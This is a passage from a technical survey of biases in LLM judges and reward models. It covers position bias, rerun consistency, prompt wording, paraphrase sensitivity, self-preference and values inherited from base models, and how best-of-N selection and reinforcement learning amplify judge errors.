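To measure the effects of order and repeated runs on a prompted judge, a researcher shows it every pair of answers in both orders and repeats each order several times with identical input. Comparing the two orders gives the judge's consistency, which is the share of pairs on which it picks the same answer both times. The same comparison gives its position bias, which is a net preference for the answer in a particular slot. Comparing repeated runs of one order gives test–retest reliability, which is the judge's agreement with itself on identical input.

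Suppose a judge grades 100 pairs in both orders and never calls a tie. It picks the same answer both times on 62 pairs, whichever answer comes first on 30, and whichever comes second on 8. Its consistency is 62%, and its net bias towards the first slot is 30 − 8 = 22 points. Of its 200 verdicts, 62 + 60 = 122 go to the first slot, or 61%. Some researchers instead report how far this share is from 50%, which is 11 points here, so published figures for the same behaviour can differ by a factor of two.

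If rerunning one order changes 10 verdicts in 100, roughly 10 of the 38 contradictions would have appeared even without swapping the order. Those 10 should be split evenly between the two slots, so they don't explain the 22 points.

### What swapping the order can and cannot fix

The usual remedy is to run both orders and treat contradictory pairs as ties. This cancels the preference for a position, because each answer appears in each position once, but it doesn't show which answer is better. If a judge always picked the first answer, every pair would become a tie, and the results would no longer favour a position but also wouldn't distinguish better answers from worse ones. In the example, 38 pairs end as ties, and some of the 62 consistent verdicts may still be wrong. JudgeBench's two-order rule penalises contradictory verdicts but can't determine which verdict is right.

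Some judges change their verdicts when the two answers are swapped, even though they favour neither slot overall. In PRIMEAPE, Mikhailov and colleagues gave each judge a position score from −1 (always the second slot) to +1 (always the first). Qwen3-32B scored −0.01, yet only 68% of its verdicts stayed the same after the swap. It picked the same slot twice in about 11% of comparisons, so most of the changes involved a tie in one order. Swapping has no slot preference to correct here, and it leaves about a third of the comparisons unsettled. The team ran each order only once, so some of the changes may be random.

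Repeating a comparison with the answers in the same order doesn't remove position bias. With four runs per pair, it is therefore better to use two in each order.

### Judges that repeat the same biased verdict

*Reliability without Validity*, the 2026 audit of 21 judges, tested 17 of them repeatedly, with three to five runs per pair at temperature 0. The table shows seven of these judges. The position bias figures come from a separate run on MT-Bench.

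| Judge | Verdict changes on rerun, MT-Bench | Verdict changes with order, MT-Bench | Position bias | Verdict changes with order, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.8% | 18.9% | 0.192 | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.2% | 12.2% | 0.125 | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.1% | 12.7% | 0.047 | 38.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.8% | 11.4% | 0.083 | 10.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 8.3% | 9.5% | 0.004 | 12.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.1% | 13.7% | 0.013 | 19.6% |
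| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 3.8% | 0.004 | 2.2% |

The rerun column is one minus the published test–retest reliability. The auditors describe that reliability as corrected for chance, but it fits their other figures better as the plain share of verdicts that matched. If it is corrected, verdicts changed on rerun less often than the column shows.

Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash have the highest test–retest reliability on MT-Bench, 0.992 and 0.988, and also the strongest position bias. The auditors call this combination the consistency–bias paradox. The two results are compatible, because a judge that always picks the answer shown first would repeat its verdicts perfectly. Developers who check only whether a judge gives the same verdict twice would rate these two as the best of the group.

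The size of the bias is less certain. The auditors define it as the distance of the first slot's share from one half, which can't exceed half the share of verdicts that change with the order. That would limit Qwen to 0.095, yet the table lists 0.192. They may have reported the full difference between the slots, in which case nearly all of Qwen's contradictory verdicts favor the same slot. Ties could also distort the figure, because they lower the first slot's share without showing any preference for the second. Under the stated definition, neither judge could exceed the auditors' 0.10 threshold for severe bias unless ties raised its score. The main finding doesn't depend on the exact figure, since Qwen changes under 1% of its verdicts on a rerun and almost 19% when the order is swapped.

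GPT-5.4-mini changes about as many verdicts as Gemini 2.5 Flash when the order is swapped, but the rerun column shows that it changes nearly as many when the order stays the same. Most of its contradictions are therefore random, while most of Gemini's come from the order. For Claude Opus 4.6, swapping has no visible effect beyond that of a rerun.

All of these results come from one instruction template at temperature 0, with little or no reasoning, and other settings could change them.

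### Close answers and the first slot

A slot preference should matter most when the judge sees little difference between the answers. Suppose the probability of picking the first answer is

P(first) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + q)))

where a is the pull of the first slot and q is the quality advantage that the judge sees in the first answer. Let a be 0.5. If the better answer has a clear advantage of 3, the judge picks it 97% of the time when it comes first and 92% when it comes second. If the advantage is only 0.2, the figures are 67% and 43%. The same pull now changes the result by 24 points instead of 5, and it makes the better answer lose more often than not from the second slot.

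The audit is indirect evidence for this. Across the 17 judges, the share of verdicts that change with the order averages 9.9% on MT-Bench and 17.3% on JudgeBench, where the wrong answer is harder to spot. It rises for 13 judges and falls for four, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two most accurate on JudgeBench. The effect of order seems to depend on how large a quality gap the judge can detect. Every JudgeBench pair has one right and one wrong answer, so the gap is large for a judge that can solve the problem but undetectable for one that can't. But the two benchmarks also differ in subject and in the use of ties, so a direct test would have to vary the quality gap within one set of questions.

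Mikhailov and colleagues found a similar divide between strong and weak judges. The twelve judges pick the first slot in both orders in 15.0% of comparisons and the second slot in both orders in 4.2%. Their average position score is +0.14, but scores vary widely between judges. Qwen2.5-7B scores +0.48 and Llama-3.1-8B +0.30, while the five judges that agree most with people score between −0.07 and +0.01. GPT-5, at −0.07, slightly favours the second slot.

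The preference also varies with the criterion being judged. It is strongest for relevance (+0.20) and weakest for naturalness (+0.06). People called a tie about equally often on both criteria (43% and 38%), so the closeness of the responses doesn't explain the difference. The preference varies by language too. It is +0.20 to +0.21 for English, Norwegian and Spanish, and +0.07 to +0.09 for Hindi, Yoruba and French. As with length bias, the language itself may not be the cause.

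Position bias can raise a judge's apparent accuracy. Excluding ties, the annotators in PRIMEAPE preferred the answer labelled A in 58% to 64% of judgments on every criterion except safety. Either those answers were better or the annotators also favoured the first slot. In both cases, a judge that favours the first slot will agree with the annotators more often if it sees the pairs only in that order.

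### The wording of the grading instruction

The instruction given to the judge also should not affect which answer is better. Mikhailov and colleagues wrote three versions of the instruction, which differ in wording and output format, and ran all twelve judges with each. They ranked the judges by agreement with people for each of the 35 combinations of seven languages and five criteria. The same judge came first under all three versions in only 4 combinations. On average, two versions put a given pair of judges in the same order roughly 80% of the time. Without the three judges that often failed to return usable verdicts, and so reliably came last, this falls to about 73%.

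These figures make the effect look larger than it is. Every language except English has 200 comparisons or fewer, so a few changed verdicts can decide which of two closely matched judges comes first. The team also ran each version only once, so it can't say how many of the changes a rerun would have produced. Averaged over the criteria, the version the team chose for each language scored within 1.1 points of the best one, and the same judge ranked first with both. The scores are on a 0–100 scale that weights both answers and ties equally.

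Larger changes to the instruction have a more consistent effect. The team asked judges to assess all five criteria in one call or one criterion per call, with or without written reasons. When judges wrote reasons, splitting the criteria lowered the agreement of all twelve, by 3.0 points on average. Without written reasons, the average change was only 0.2 points.

Asking for reasons raised agreement by 1.4 points in the joint calls and lowered it by 1.5 in the separate ones. The gain in the joint calls came from the three judges that had given many unusable verdicts. Their agreement rose by 7.0 points as more of their replies became usable. Six of the other nine judges got worse. An instruction to explain the verdict that helps in one setup may therefore not help in another.

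### Option order in reward models

A scalar reward model that scores answers separately can't favour one because of its position in a comparison, but the order of items inside the question can still affect its scores. Fein and colleagues gave their five reward models multiple-choice questions and placed the correct option in each position from A to D. The models scored each possible reply separately, with the full list of options included in the question. In a second version, the options appeared in an ordinary sentence ("The answer is either …"), and the team compared accuracy when the correct option came first with accuracy when it came last.

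The table shows results on GSM8K and on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. The first two numeric columns give the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions. For example, accuracies of 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% would have a standard deviation of about 11 points.

| Reward model | A–D, GSM8K | A–D, MMLU | First–last gap, GSM8K | First–last gap, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 27.7 | 15.0 | 37.2 | 19.1 |
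| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 17.2 | 1.4 | 4.4 | 3.3 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 10.8 | 5.3 | 18.2 | 3.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 7.8 | 2.0 | 7.5 | 2.1 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 7.6 | 0.8 | 24.3 | 1.8 |

The paper summarises the deviations as 2% to 28% across positions, but only DeBERTa reaches the upper end. The four newer models range from 0.8 to 17.2 over all four question sets. DeBERTa favours the last option, whereas the newer models favour the first over the last.

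The newer models are much more sensitive to option order on the maths questions than on MMLU. The replies contain only a final answer, and a model that can't write out a solution has little to check that number against. The position of an option may then decide the result, as it does when a prompted judge can't tell two answers apart.

Fein and colleagues tried to remove the effect with the method they had used for length. On GSM8K, the method cut DeBERTa's deviation from 27.7 to 4.3. The newer models changed far less. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B's deviation fell from 17.2 to 16.0, and Skywork-Llama-8B's stayed at about 7.6.

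### Rewording that keeps the meaning

A reward model normally gives the same score when rerun, so the closest equivalent test is to reword the text. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applies 28 kinds of change to the pairs in the original RewardBench. Some are paraphrases, typos or translations into Spanish and back. Others are artificial, such as adding ten quotation marks on each side of the text, or specific to one subject, such as shortening variable names in a program. Most of the changes apply equally to both answers, so the better answer should still score higher.

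The team tested seven leading scalar reward models and three generative ones, which compare two answers and pick the better one. The two kinds lost similar amounts of accuracy, whether the changes were natural or artificial. The scalar model with the highest original accuracy lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes. The generative models were among the best on a reward-model leaderboard and may be closer to fine-tuned judges than to general chat models, so prompted judges may not show a similar loss.

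In RewardBench's maths pairs, the right solution always puts its final answer in a LaTeX box, and the wrong one always puts it under an "Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from over 95% to as low as 73%. Part of the high maths scores therefore came from recognising the format, regardless of any contamination.

For a detailed breakdown, the team trained its own reward model on human ratings. It then trained another with an added penalty,

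α × (score of the answer − score of its paraphrase)²

which pushes the model to give both wordings the same score. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over all the changes, and the loss in points from paraphrasing alone.

| Area | Standard: original → changed | Loss from paraphrase | With penalty: original → changed | Loss from paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 78.3 | 5.0 | 90.5 → 82.6 | 1.4 |
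| Difficult chat | 70.6 → 54.1 | 6.6 | 66.4 → 57.7 | 6.4 |
| Safety | 84.6 → 75.3 | 11.8 | 78.9 → 73.1 | 3.9 |
| Maths and code | 86.6 → 65.9 | 4.9 | 84.9 → 69.1 | 5.5 |

The penalty makes the model steadier under changes it never saw in training, but partly because its accuracy on the original pairs is lower. On the changed pairs, accuracy rises by 3 to 4 points in three areas and falls by 2 in safety. Oddly, training on paraphrases hardly reduced the drop in accuracy that paraphrases cause in difficult chat, and it slightly increased the drop in maths and code.

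As in JudgeBiasBench, the loss of accuracy understates how many verdicts change. If rewording reverses a random share f of a model's verdicts, its accuracy p falls by f × (2p − 1). The standard model's 5.0-point loss in chat would then mean that about 6% of its verdicts changed, and its 6.6-point loss in difficult chat that about 16% did. Some of those changes may be justified, since a language model wrote the paraphrases and the team checked only a small sample by hand.

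Skywork's second generation came out a few months after the seven leading models. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) tests reward models built on Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 with the same 28 changes, to compare training methods.

### Telling noise from bias

For prompted judges, differences between identical runs are noise. If swapping the order of the responses changes a judge's verdicts but the judge favours neither slot overall, as with Kimi K2.5, those changes are also noise, even if a particular pair comes out the same way on most reruns. The slot preferences of Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash are bias, because collecting more data in the same order would not remove them.

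The wording of the instruction fits neither category neatly. PRIMEAPE doesn't show that any one version shifts verdicts towards a particular kind of answer, as a bias would. But averaging out the effect of wording requires using several instructions, not just grading more pairs with the same one.

Option order biases the newer reward models towards the first option over the last, and DeBERTa towards the last. Reward models' reliance on answer format in maths is also a bias. Several of the more adversarial changes in reWordBench pushed accuracy well below 50%, which random errors can't do. One change in the benchmark adds the comment "bad" to every line of the correct program and "good" to every line of the wrong one.

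The effect of ordinary paraphrasing looks more like noise, since it has no known common direction. Only new wordings can average it out. Taking the mean score of several paraphrases of an answer would reduce this noise in a reward model, much as averaging repeated runs reduces random variation in a prompted judge's scores, provided that the paraphrases keep the meaning.

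## Testing whether a judge favours its own or related models

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers above what their quality warrants. The tests so far change one feature, such as an answer's length or position, and keep the rest the same, but changing which model wrote an answer also changes the answer itself. If GPT-4o prefers its own answer to another model's, it may be biased, or its answer may be better. Measuring self-preference therefore requires an independent estimate of quality.

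Suppose a judge compares its own answers with a rival's and picks its own 65% of the time. If the answers were equally good, an unbiased judge would pick its own 50% of the time, so the raw preference is 15 points. Human experts who see the same pairs pick the judge's answers 61% of the time, so 11 of the 15 points reflect better answers and only 4 are self-preference. This correction can also raise the estimate. A judge that picks its own answers 50% of the time shows no raw preference, but if the experts pick them only 42% of the time, its self-preference is 8 points.

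### Subtracting a gold verdict

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, use this subtraction. Let δ be the true quality advantage of the judge's own answer, b the bonus that the judge gives its own work, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Then

self-preference = average over questions of [σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)]

The first term is how often the judge picks its own answer, and the second is how often an unbiased judge would pick it. The team estimated the second term with a "gold" verdict combined from three other chat models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. On 100 pairs that people also judged, the stronger model won 66% of the time under the gold verdict and 63% under the human one. But the two verdicts agreed on only 74% of the pairs (kappa 0.43), so the gold verdict is better for estimating win rates than for judging individual pairs.

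Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answers over Llama-3.1-70B's in 52.3% of cases, while Llama, judging the same pairs, picked Qwen's in 50.0%. Qwen's answers won 54.5% of the time under the gold verdict, so Qwen underrated its own answers by 2.2 points and Llama overrated its own by 4.5. Without subtracting the gold rate, Qwen would have seemed to favour itself slightly. With 500 questions, and if judge and gold disagree on about a quarter of them, the margin of error is a little over 4 points, so even Llama's result is borderline.

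Chen and colleagues' main finding is that larger models favour themselves less. Against the same Llama-3.1-70B, the self-preference score falls from 41.7 points for a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to 2.1 for one with 14 billion. But a small model that couldn't tell the answers apart would also score high. If its answers won 8% of the time under the gold verdict and it judged by flipping a coin, it would pick them 50% of the time and score 42 points. Guessing would lower a strong model's score, because its answers deserve to win more than half the time. The test therefore can't separate a small model's bias from its inability to judge.

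*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reproduces four well-known studies of self-preference and adds a control group of matched outputs. On average, the judges' uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. Half of the reported values were no longer statistically significant, and 44% of the experiments showed no bias or a negative one. Some evidence of self-preference remained, but much less than the original studies suggested.

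Real quality explains another part of apparent self-preference. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) compares models' preferences with objectively correct answers and finds that when strong models favour their own answers, those answers are mostly right. But when a strong model's own answer is wrong, it prefers that answer more often than a weak model prefers its own wrong answers, particularly on maths and exam questions. This may not be self-preference either, because a model that makes a subtle mistake when solving a problem may overlook the same mistake when grading, whoever made it. Giving the judge another model's answer with the same mistake would help distinguish the two explanations. Self-preference can't explain Claude 3.5 Sonnet's weak JudgeBench score on pairs it wrote itself, since both answers were its own.

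### Regression on human ratings

Some judges mark everyone generously, which a simple comparison of their marks with human marks would mistake for favouritism. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, separate the two with a regression:

judge's score = a + β × human score + γ × own + λ × family

Here "own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer, "family" is 1 if another model from the same family wrote it, and each is 0 otherwise. The term a accounts for the judge's general leniency and for differences between grading criteria. β measures how closely the judge's scores follow human scores, γ measures its preference for its own answers, and λ measures its preference for answers from related models. For example, if a is 0, β is 0.8, γ is 0.25 and people rate two answers at 0.5 each, the judge gives 0.65 to the answer it wrote and 0.40 to one from an unrelated model.

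The team had nine models answer 596 prompts and then judge all the answers. Three trained people also rated each answer on six criteria, such as completeness and faithfulness to the source. Both GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet inflated the scores of their own answers, while Claude v2 and Claude 3 Sonnet barely did. Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low, especially on faithfulness, where the human raters saw little difference between the models. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, but the Llama and Mistral judges did not.

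Self-preference is small but large enough to change a ranking. It is similar in size to the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which is only about 0.02 on a scale where most averages lie between 0.90 and 1.0.

Errors in the human ratings could create some of this pattern. Suppose a model's answers are 0.05 better than the others, but the human scores are so noisy that the regression attributes only 60% of that difference to quality and counts the remaining 0.02 as self-preference. This error makes strong models appear to favour themselves and weak models appear to mark themselves down, which roughly matches the results for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 8B.

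Model quality doesn't fully explain self-preference, since GPT-3.5 Turbo is not a strong model and also favours itself. Spiliopoulou and colleagues also got similar results when they replaced the human scores with average scores from judges in other families. Adding a term for the average quality of each model being judged would be a more direct check, and the data allow it because every judge scored every model.

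### Holding the answer fixed

A judge's ranking of its own answer can also be compared with other judges' rankings of that same answer. This removes differences in quality between answers without requiring a gold verdict. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, define

rank bias = average rank from the other judges − rank from the answer's own model

If the other judges place an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it places it third, the rank bias is +2.

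Eight models from four developers answered 620 questions that practising US doctors had submitted to a clinical question service. Each model marked and ranked all eight answers to every question. The answers appeared in random order without the models' names. The first two columns of numbers below are calculated from the win rates and rank biases that Ansari and colleagues report. The last column compares marks from 0 to 5 instead of ranks.

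| Judge | Rank it gives its own answers | Rank the other seven give them | Rank bias | Bias in marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | +2.22 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 | +0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 | +0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 | +0.55 |
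| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 | −0.09 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 | 0.00 |

All eight judges rank their own answers higher than the other judges do, by 1.22 places on average. Marks are an unreliable measure of this self-preference. GPT-5.6 Terra marks its own answers 0.75 lower than the other judges do but still ranks them near the top, presumably because it marks everyone harshly. Win rates are also unreliable, because a judge that favours its own answers may be ranking them correctly. Claude Opus 5 ranks its own answers above 99.4% of competing answers, but the other judges also rank Opus first overall.

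Opus's rank bias can't be much more than one place, because the other judges already place it second on average. Its score of +0.97 is almost at that maximum, so Opus may favour itself more strongly than the score shows.

Guessing also affects ranks, because a judge that ranks at random places every answer at 4.5 on average. The two Qwen models' answers rank near the bottom, so random errors alone would move them up, though Ansari and colleagues treat these models as clear evidence that even models with weak answers favour themselves. The other six results are stronger evidence, because those judges rank their own answers above both the other judges' average and the middle of the list, which guessing can't explain.

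The other judges also rank their own answers too high, which lowers the remaining seven by an average of one seventh as much. Correcting for this reduces the average bias from 1.22 places to about 1.07.

A more serious limitation is that Ansari and colleagues have not finished their comparison with doctors' rankings. The test shows that GPT-5.6 Sol rates its own answers higher than seven other judges do, but not that Sol is wrong. Sol could in principle detect a clinical strength that the others miss. This explanation is less likely to hold for all eight judges, because each would have to be right about its own answers and the other seven wrong.

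### How much of the preference extends to relatives

Ansari and colleagues also compared judges by family. On average, judges ranked the two answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. The researchers say this average can't separate a preference for related models' answers from a preference for the judge's own, because it includes both. But the two published averages can be used together to estimate each preference.

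Suppose a judge ranks its own answer x places higher than judges from other families do, and the answer from the other model in its family y places higher. The family average gives (x + y)/2 = 1.27. The rank bias compares the judge with seven others, one of which is a relative that also ranks the judge's answer y places higher, so x − y/7 = 1.22. Solving these gives x ≈ 1.4 and y ≈ 1.2. If the averages weight all judges and answers equally, a judge favours its relative's answers almost as strongly as its own, so most of what the test measures would be family preference.

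Judging a model's outputs with another model from the same developer may not avoid self-preference. On these figures, having GPT-5.6 Terra judge GPT-5.6 Sol, or the reverse, would remove little of the bias.

### Recognition, familiar wording and shared training data

One proposed cause is that judges recognise their own writing. Ansari and colleagues report that Panickssery, Bowman and Feng showed in 2024 that chat models can recognise and favour their own texts in tasks such as summarising news. If this explained the bias, telling judges which model wrote each answer should strengthen it, but on 200 of the medical questions doing so reduced the average bias from 1.24 places to 1.15. Hiding the names therefore doesn't remedy the bias. Recognition could still be the cause, because the name would add no information for a judge that already recognised its own style.

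Judges may also favour their own answers because the wording is familiar. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri found that judges tend to rate text with low perplexity higher than people do. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model, so a model's own answers usually have low perplexity for it. Models from one developer probably write alike, which would explain why judges favour related models nearly as much as themselves. However, shared standards for a good medical answer would produce the same pattern. Familiarity also can't fully explain the results, because Llama 3 8B's own answers should have low perplexity for it, yet it marks them down for faithfulness.

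Chen and colleagues tested the role of style by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in the same style. When it rewrote the answers to be more attractive, the self-preference score of the base model Llama-3.1-8B (the version without chat training) fell from 18.7 points to 7.2, and that of Llama-3.1-70B fell from 3.3 to 1.4. Part of the drop may be due to changes in quality rather than style. If DeepSeek-V3 also improved the weaker answers, the quality gap would shrink, which would lower the score even of a judge that guesses. The team checked that the rewritten answers kept a similar overall meaning, but that check could easily miss a corrected mistake.

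They also trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 200,000 conversations. This lowered Llama's score from 10.5 points to 2.1 and Qwen's from 2.1 to 1.1, though only Llama's drop is clearly larger than the likely margin of error. The developers' own chat versions, which were trained differently, scored 6.1 for Llama and 7.6 for Qwen. Training on the same data may make the two models write more alike and so favour their own answers less.

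Shared training data can also link a judge to a model from another developer. If a developer trains a new model on GPT-4o's answers and then uses GPT-4o to evaluate it, the new model may write like GPT-4o, and the judge may favour it for that. Researchers call this preference leakage. Comparing judges by developer would miss it, because the two models would count as unrelated. Chen and colleagues tried to avoid preference leakage by taking their gold judges from different model families than the models they tested.

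### Which model's style a reward model rewards

A scalar reward model doesn't write answers, so it can't favour its own. The nearest equivalents are favouring answers from models in the same family as its base model (the language model it was trained from) and giving higher scores to text to which a particular language model assigns high probability.

On the first, Malik and colleagues found that reward models rank answers from their own base model's lineage slightly higher on average, according to Fein and colleagues. Fein and colleagues themselves measured the second. For each answer, they calculated how likely a language model m finds the text and compared that with nine other models:

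s_m = log-probability of the answer under m / length of the answer in bytes

Δ_m = s_m − median of s for the other models

Dividing by the number of bytes makes scores comparable across models that split text into different tokens. Subtracting the median removes the effect of text that is likely under all the models, such as common phrases. If an answer's log-probability per byte is −0.40 under Qwen2.5-7B and the median is −0.50, then Δ is +0.10, and the answer is more typical of Qwen2.5-7B than of the other models.

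The team then calculated the correlation between Δ and the reward for 4,800 answers to 2,400 user prompts. The answers came from a dataset of texts by 24 models. The table shows the correlations for four of the ten language models, with the reward model's own base in bold.

| Reward model | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-0.6B | Mean size, all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | **0.11** | 0.06 | −0.01 | 0.08 |
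| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.25 | **0.19** | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.24 | 0.17 | **0.06** | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.15 | **−0.05** | 0.12 |
| DeBERTa | 0.18 | −0.01 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

The absolute correlation averages only about 0.1, which corresponds to 1% of the variation in how the rewards rank the answers. For individual language models it reaches 0.2 to 0.4, and the strongest, 0.37, corresponds to 14% of the variation.

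These results don't show reward models favouring their own base. All five have their highest correlation with Qwen2.5-7B, which is not the base of any of them. Skywork-Qwen-8B rewards text typical of Llama-3.1-8B more than text typical of its own base, and Skywork-Qwen-0.6B slightly penalises text typical of its base.

Fein and colleagues interpret the correlations as sensitivity to model style, possibly learned from preference data containing many answers by these models. Another explanation is that good answers are more likely under Qwen2.5-7B than under weaker models such as Qwen2.5-0.5B, for which the five reward models show correlations between −0.02 and −0.20. That would also explain why five quite different reward models agree on Qwen2.5-7B.

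The calculation also pools answers to different prompts, so it has the same weakness as the pooled correlations between length and reward. Comparing only answers to the same prompt, with quality held fixed, would deal with both problems.

### Values inherited from the base model

There is clearer evidence that a base model affects a reward model's choices when a question has no correct answer. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. They looked at how each model ranked one-word replies to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

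They compared the rankings using a list of words that experts had sorted into two groups. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", concern individual goals, while communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships. Across 27 positive versions of the question, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed in another 27 versions that asked for the worst thing, so the models don't just favour certain words regardless of the question.

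The difference is medium-sized and one of degree. On average, the ten highest-scoring replies included more communion words than agency words for both groups of models, with 5 communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, and 3.7 and 2.3 for the Llama-based ones.

The team found the same contrast in the language models before reward training. They compared how likely Llama and Gemma were to give each reply, using

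score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

where p is the reply's probability under Gemma and q its probability under Llama. The first factor prevents replies that neither model would ever give from dominating the result. A reply with a probability of 10% under Gemma and 50% under Llama scores ½ × 0.6 × log 5, or about 0.48. For the question about the greatest thing, "Freedom" scored highest between two small versions of the models, and "Love" was second from the bottom, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models.

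Other differences between the ten reward models, such as their training data, could still have contributed. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own reward models from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 2 billion, using the same preference data and settings for both. With 77,000 answer pairs from Skywork, the gap between the two narrowed early in training but never closed. Both models learned from the same labels, so the remaining difference can't come from the labellers' preferences.

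More data reduced the difference between reward models built on Llama and Gemma, and with a second dataset, about 100,000 pairs largely removed it. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from both after that much training. Another team's reward models still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, but their training method was designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may have preserved its biases too.

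One-word replies are an unusual test. Most preference data probably contain little evidence about whether "freedom" is a better answer than "love", so the base model's leanings can affect the score more. The labels give much more guidance on full answers to ordinary questions, which may be why Fein and colleagues find no consistent preference for text typical of a reward model's own base.

### One failure or two

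Self-preference in prompted judges and inherited values in reward models may both arise because the probabilities a language model assigns to text can affect its verdicts after it becomes a judge. Christian and colleagues show this quite directly for reward models. For prompted judges, familiar wording is a plausible cause of self-preference, but the evidence is less direct.

On current evidence, though, self-preference and inherited values are better treated as two failures. Self-preference favours the judge's own model and its relatives. An inherited preference for freedom over love helps any model that writes about freedom, whoever developed it. The remedies also differ. Using judges from several developers can reduce the effect of self-preference on a ranking, although preference leakage may connect some of them. For inherited values, more preference data can help, and so can comparing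 reward models built on different bases.

The same experiment could test both kinds of judge. Christian and colleagues have published their reward models, including pairs that differ only in their base model. Researchers could have Llama, Gemma and several other models write full answers, then check whether the Llama-based reward model ranks Llama's answers higher than the Gemma-based one does, and whether the Gemma-based one ranks Gemma's answers higher than the Llama-based one does. If each favoured its own base's answers by a similar margin, the case for a single failure would be much stronger.

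## What happens when answers are selected or trained to please the judge

The tests so far measured a judge's errors on fixed sets of answers. Best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning favor answers that the judge overrates, so errors that are small on average can be large among the favored answers.

### Selection picks out overrated answers

Suppose a judge's score is an answer's quality plus an error, S = Q + E. Across the possible answers to a prompt, Q and E are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This judge ranks 75% of random pairs of answers correctly.

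The scores have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41, because the variances of quality and error add up. Since the highest of 64 scores averages 2.34 standard deviations above the mean, the winner scores about 2.34 × 1.41 = 3.3. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much of such a score is real:

expected quality at score s = s × Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(E))

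When quality and error have equal variances, each makes up half of the 3.3. The selected answer is therefore 1.7 standard deviations better than average, whereas a perfect judge would have picked one 2.3 standard deviations better.

If the errors are normally distributed, selecting from more answers always raises the winner's true quality, though by less than it raises the winner's score. Rare, large errors can make the winner worse as the number of answers grows. The last column of the table assumes that one answer in 1,000 has a feature that earns it 10 undeserved points, and that these answers are of average quality.

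| Answers sampled | Winner's score | Winner's quality | Winner's quality with rare large errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 64 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 1,024 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.0 |

The rare feature would lower the judge's accuracy on random answer pairs by about 0.05 percentage points, too little for any benchmark to detect. But 64% of sets of 1,024 answers would contain at least one answer with the feature, and the judge would nearly always pick such an answer as the best.

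Random and repeatable errors do equal damage in a single round of selection, but averaging repeated grades from a prompted judge reduces the random part. If half of the error variance changes from run to run, averaging four runs raises the quality of the answer selected from 64 from 1.66 to 1.84, and no number of runs can raise it above 1.91. Rerunning a scalar reward model doesn't help, because it repeats the same errors.

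A judge that compares answers in pairs can select one by knockout, which takes seven comparisons for eight answers. If the judge has an 80% chance of preferring the best answer in each comparison, that answer wins all three rounds only about half the time. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) ran such knockouts with three judges fine-tuned in different ways from the same Qwen3 model. On creative writing, the choice of judge changed the win rate of the selected answers by up to 7.6 percentage points.

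### Noise slows training, but bias steers it

Best-of-N selection leaves the model that writes the answers unchanged. Reinforcement learning changes the model (the policy), so whatever earned a high score becomes more common in later answers. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, the policy writes several answers to a prompt and the judge scores them all. Training then makes each answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

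advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

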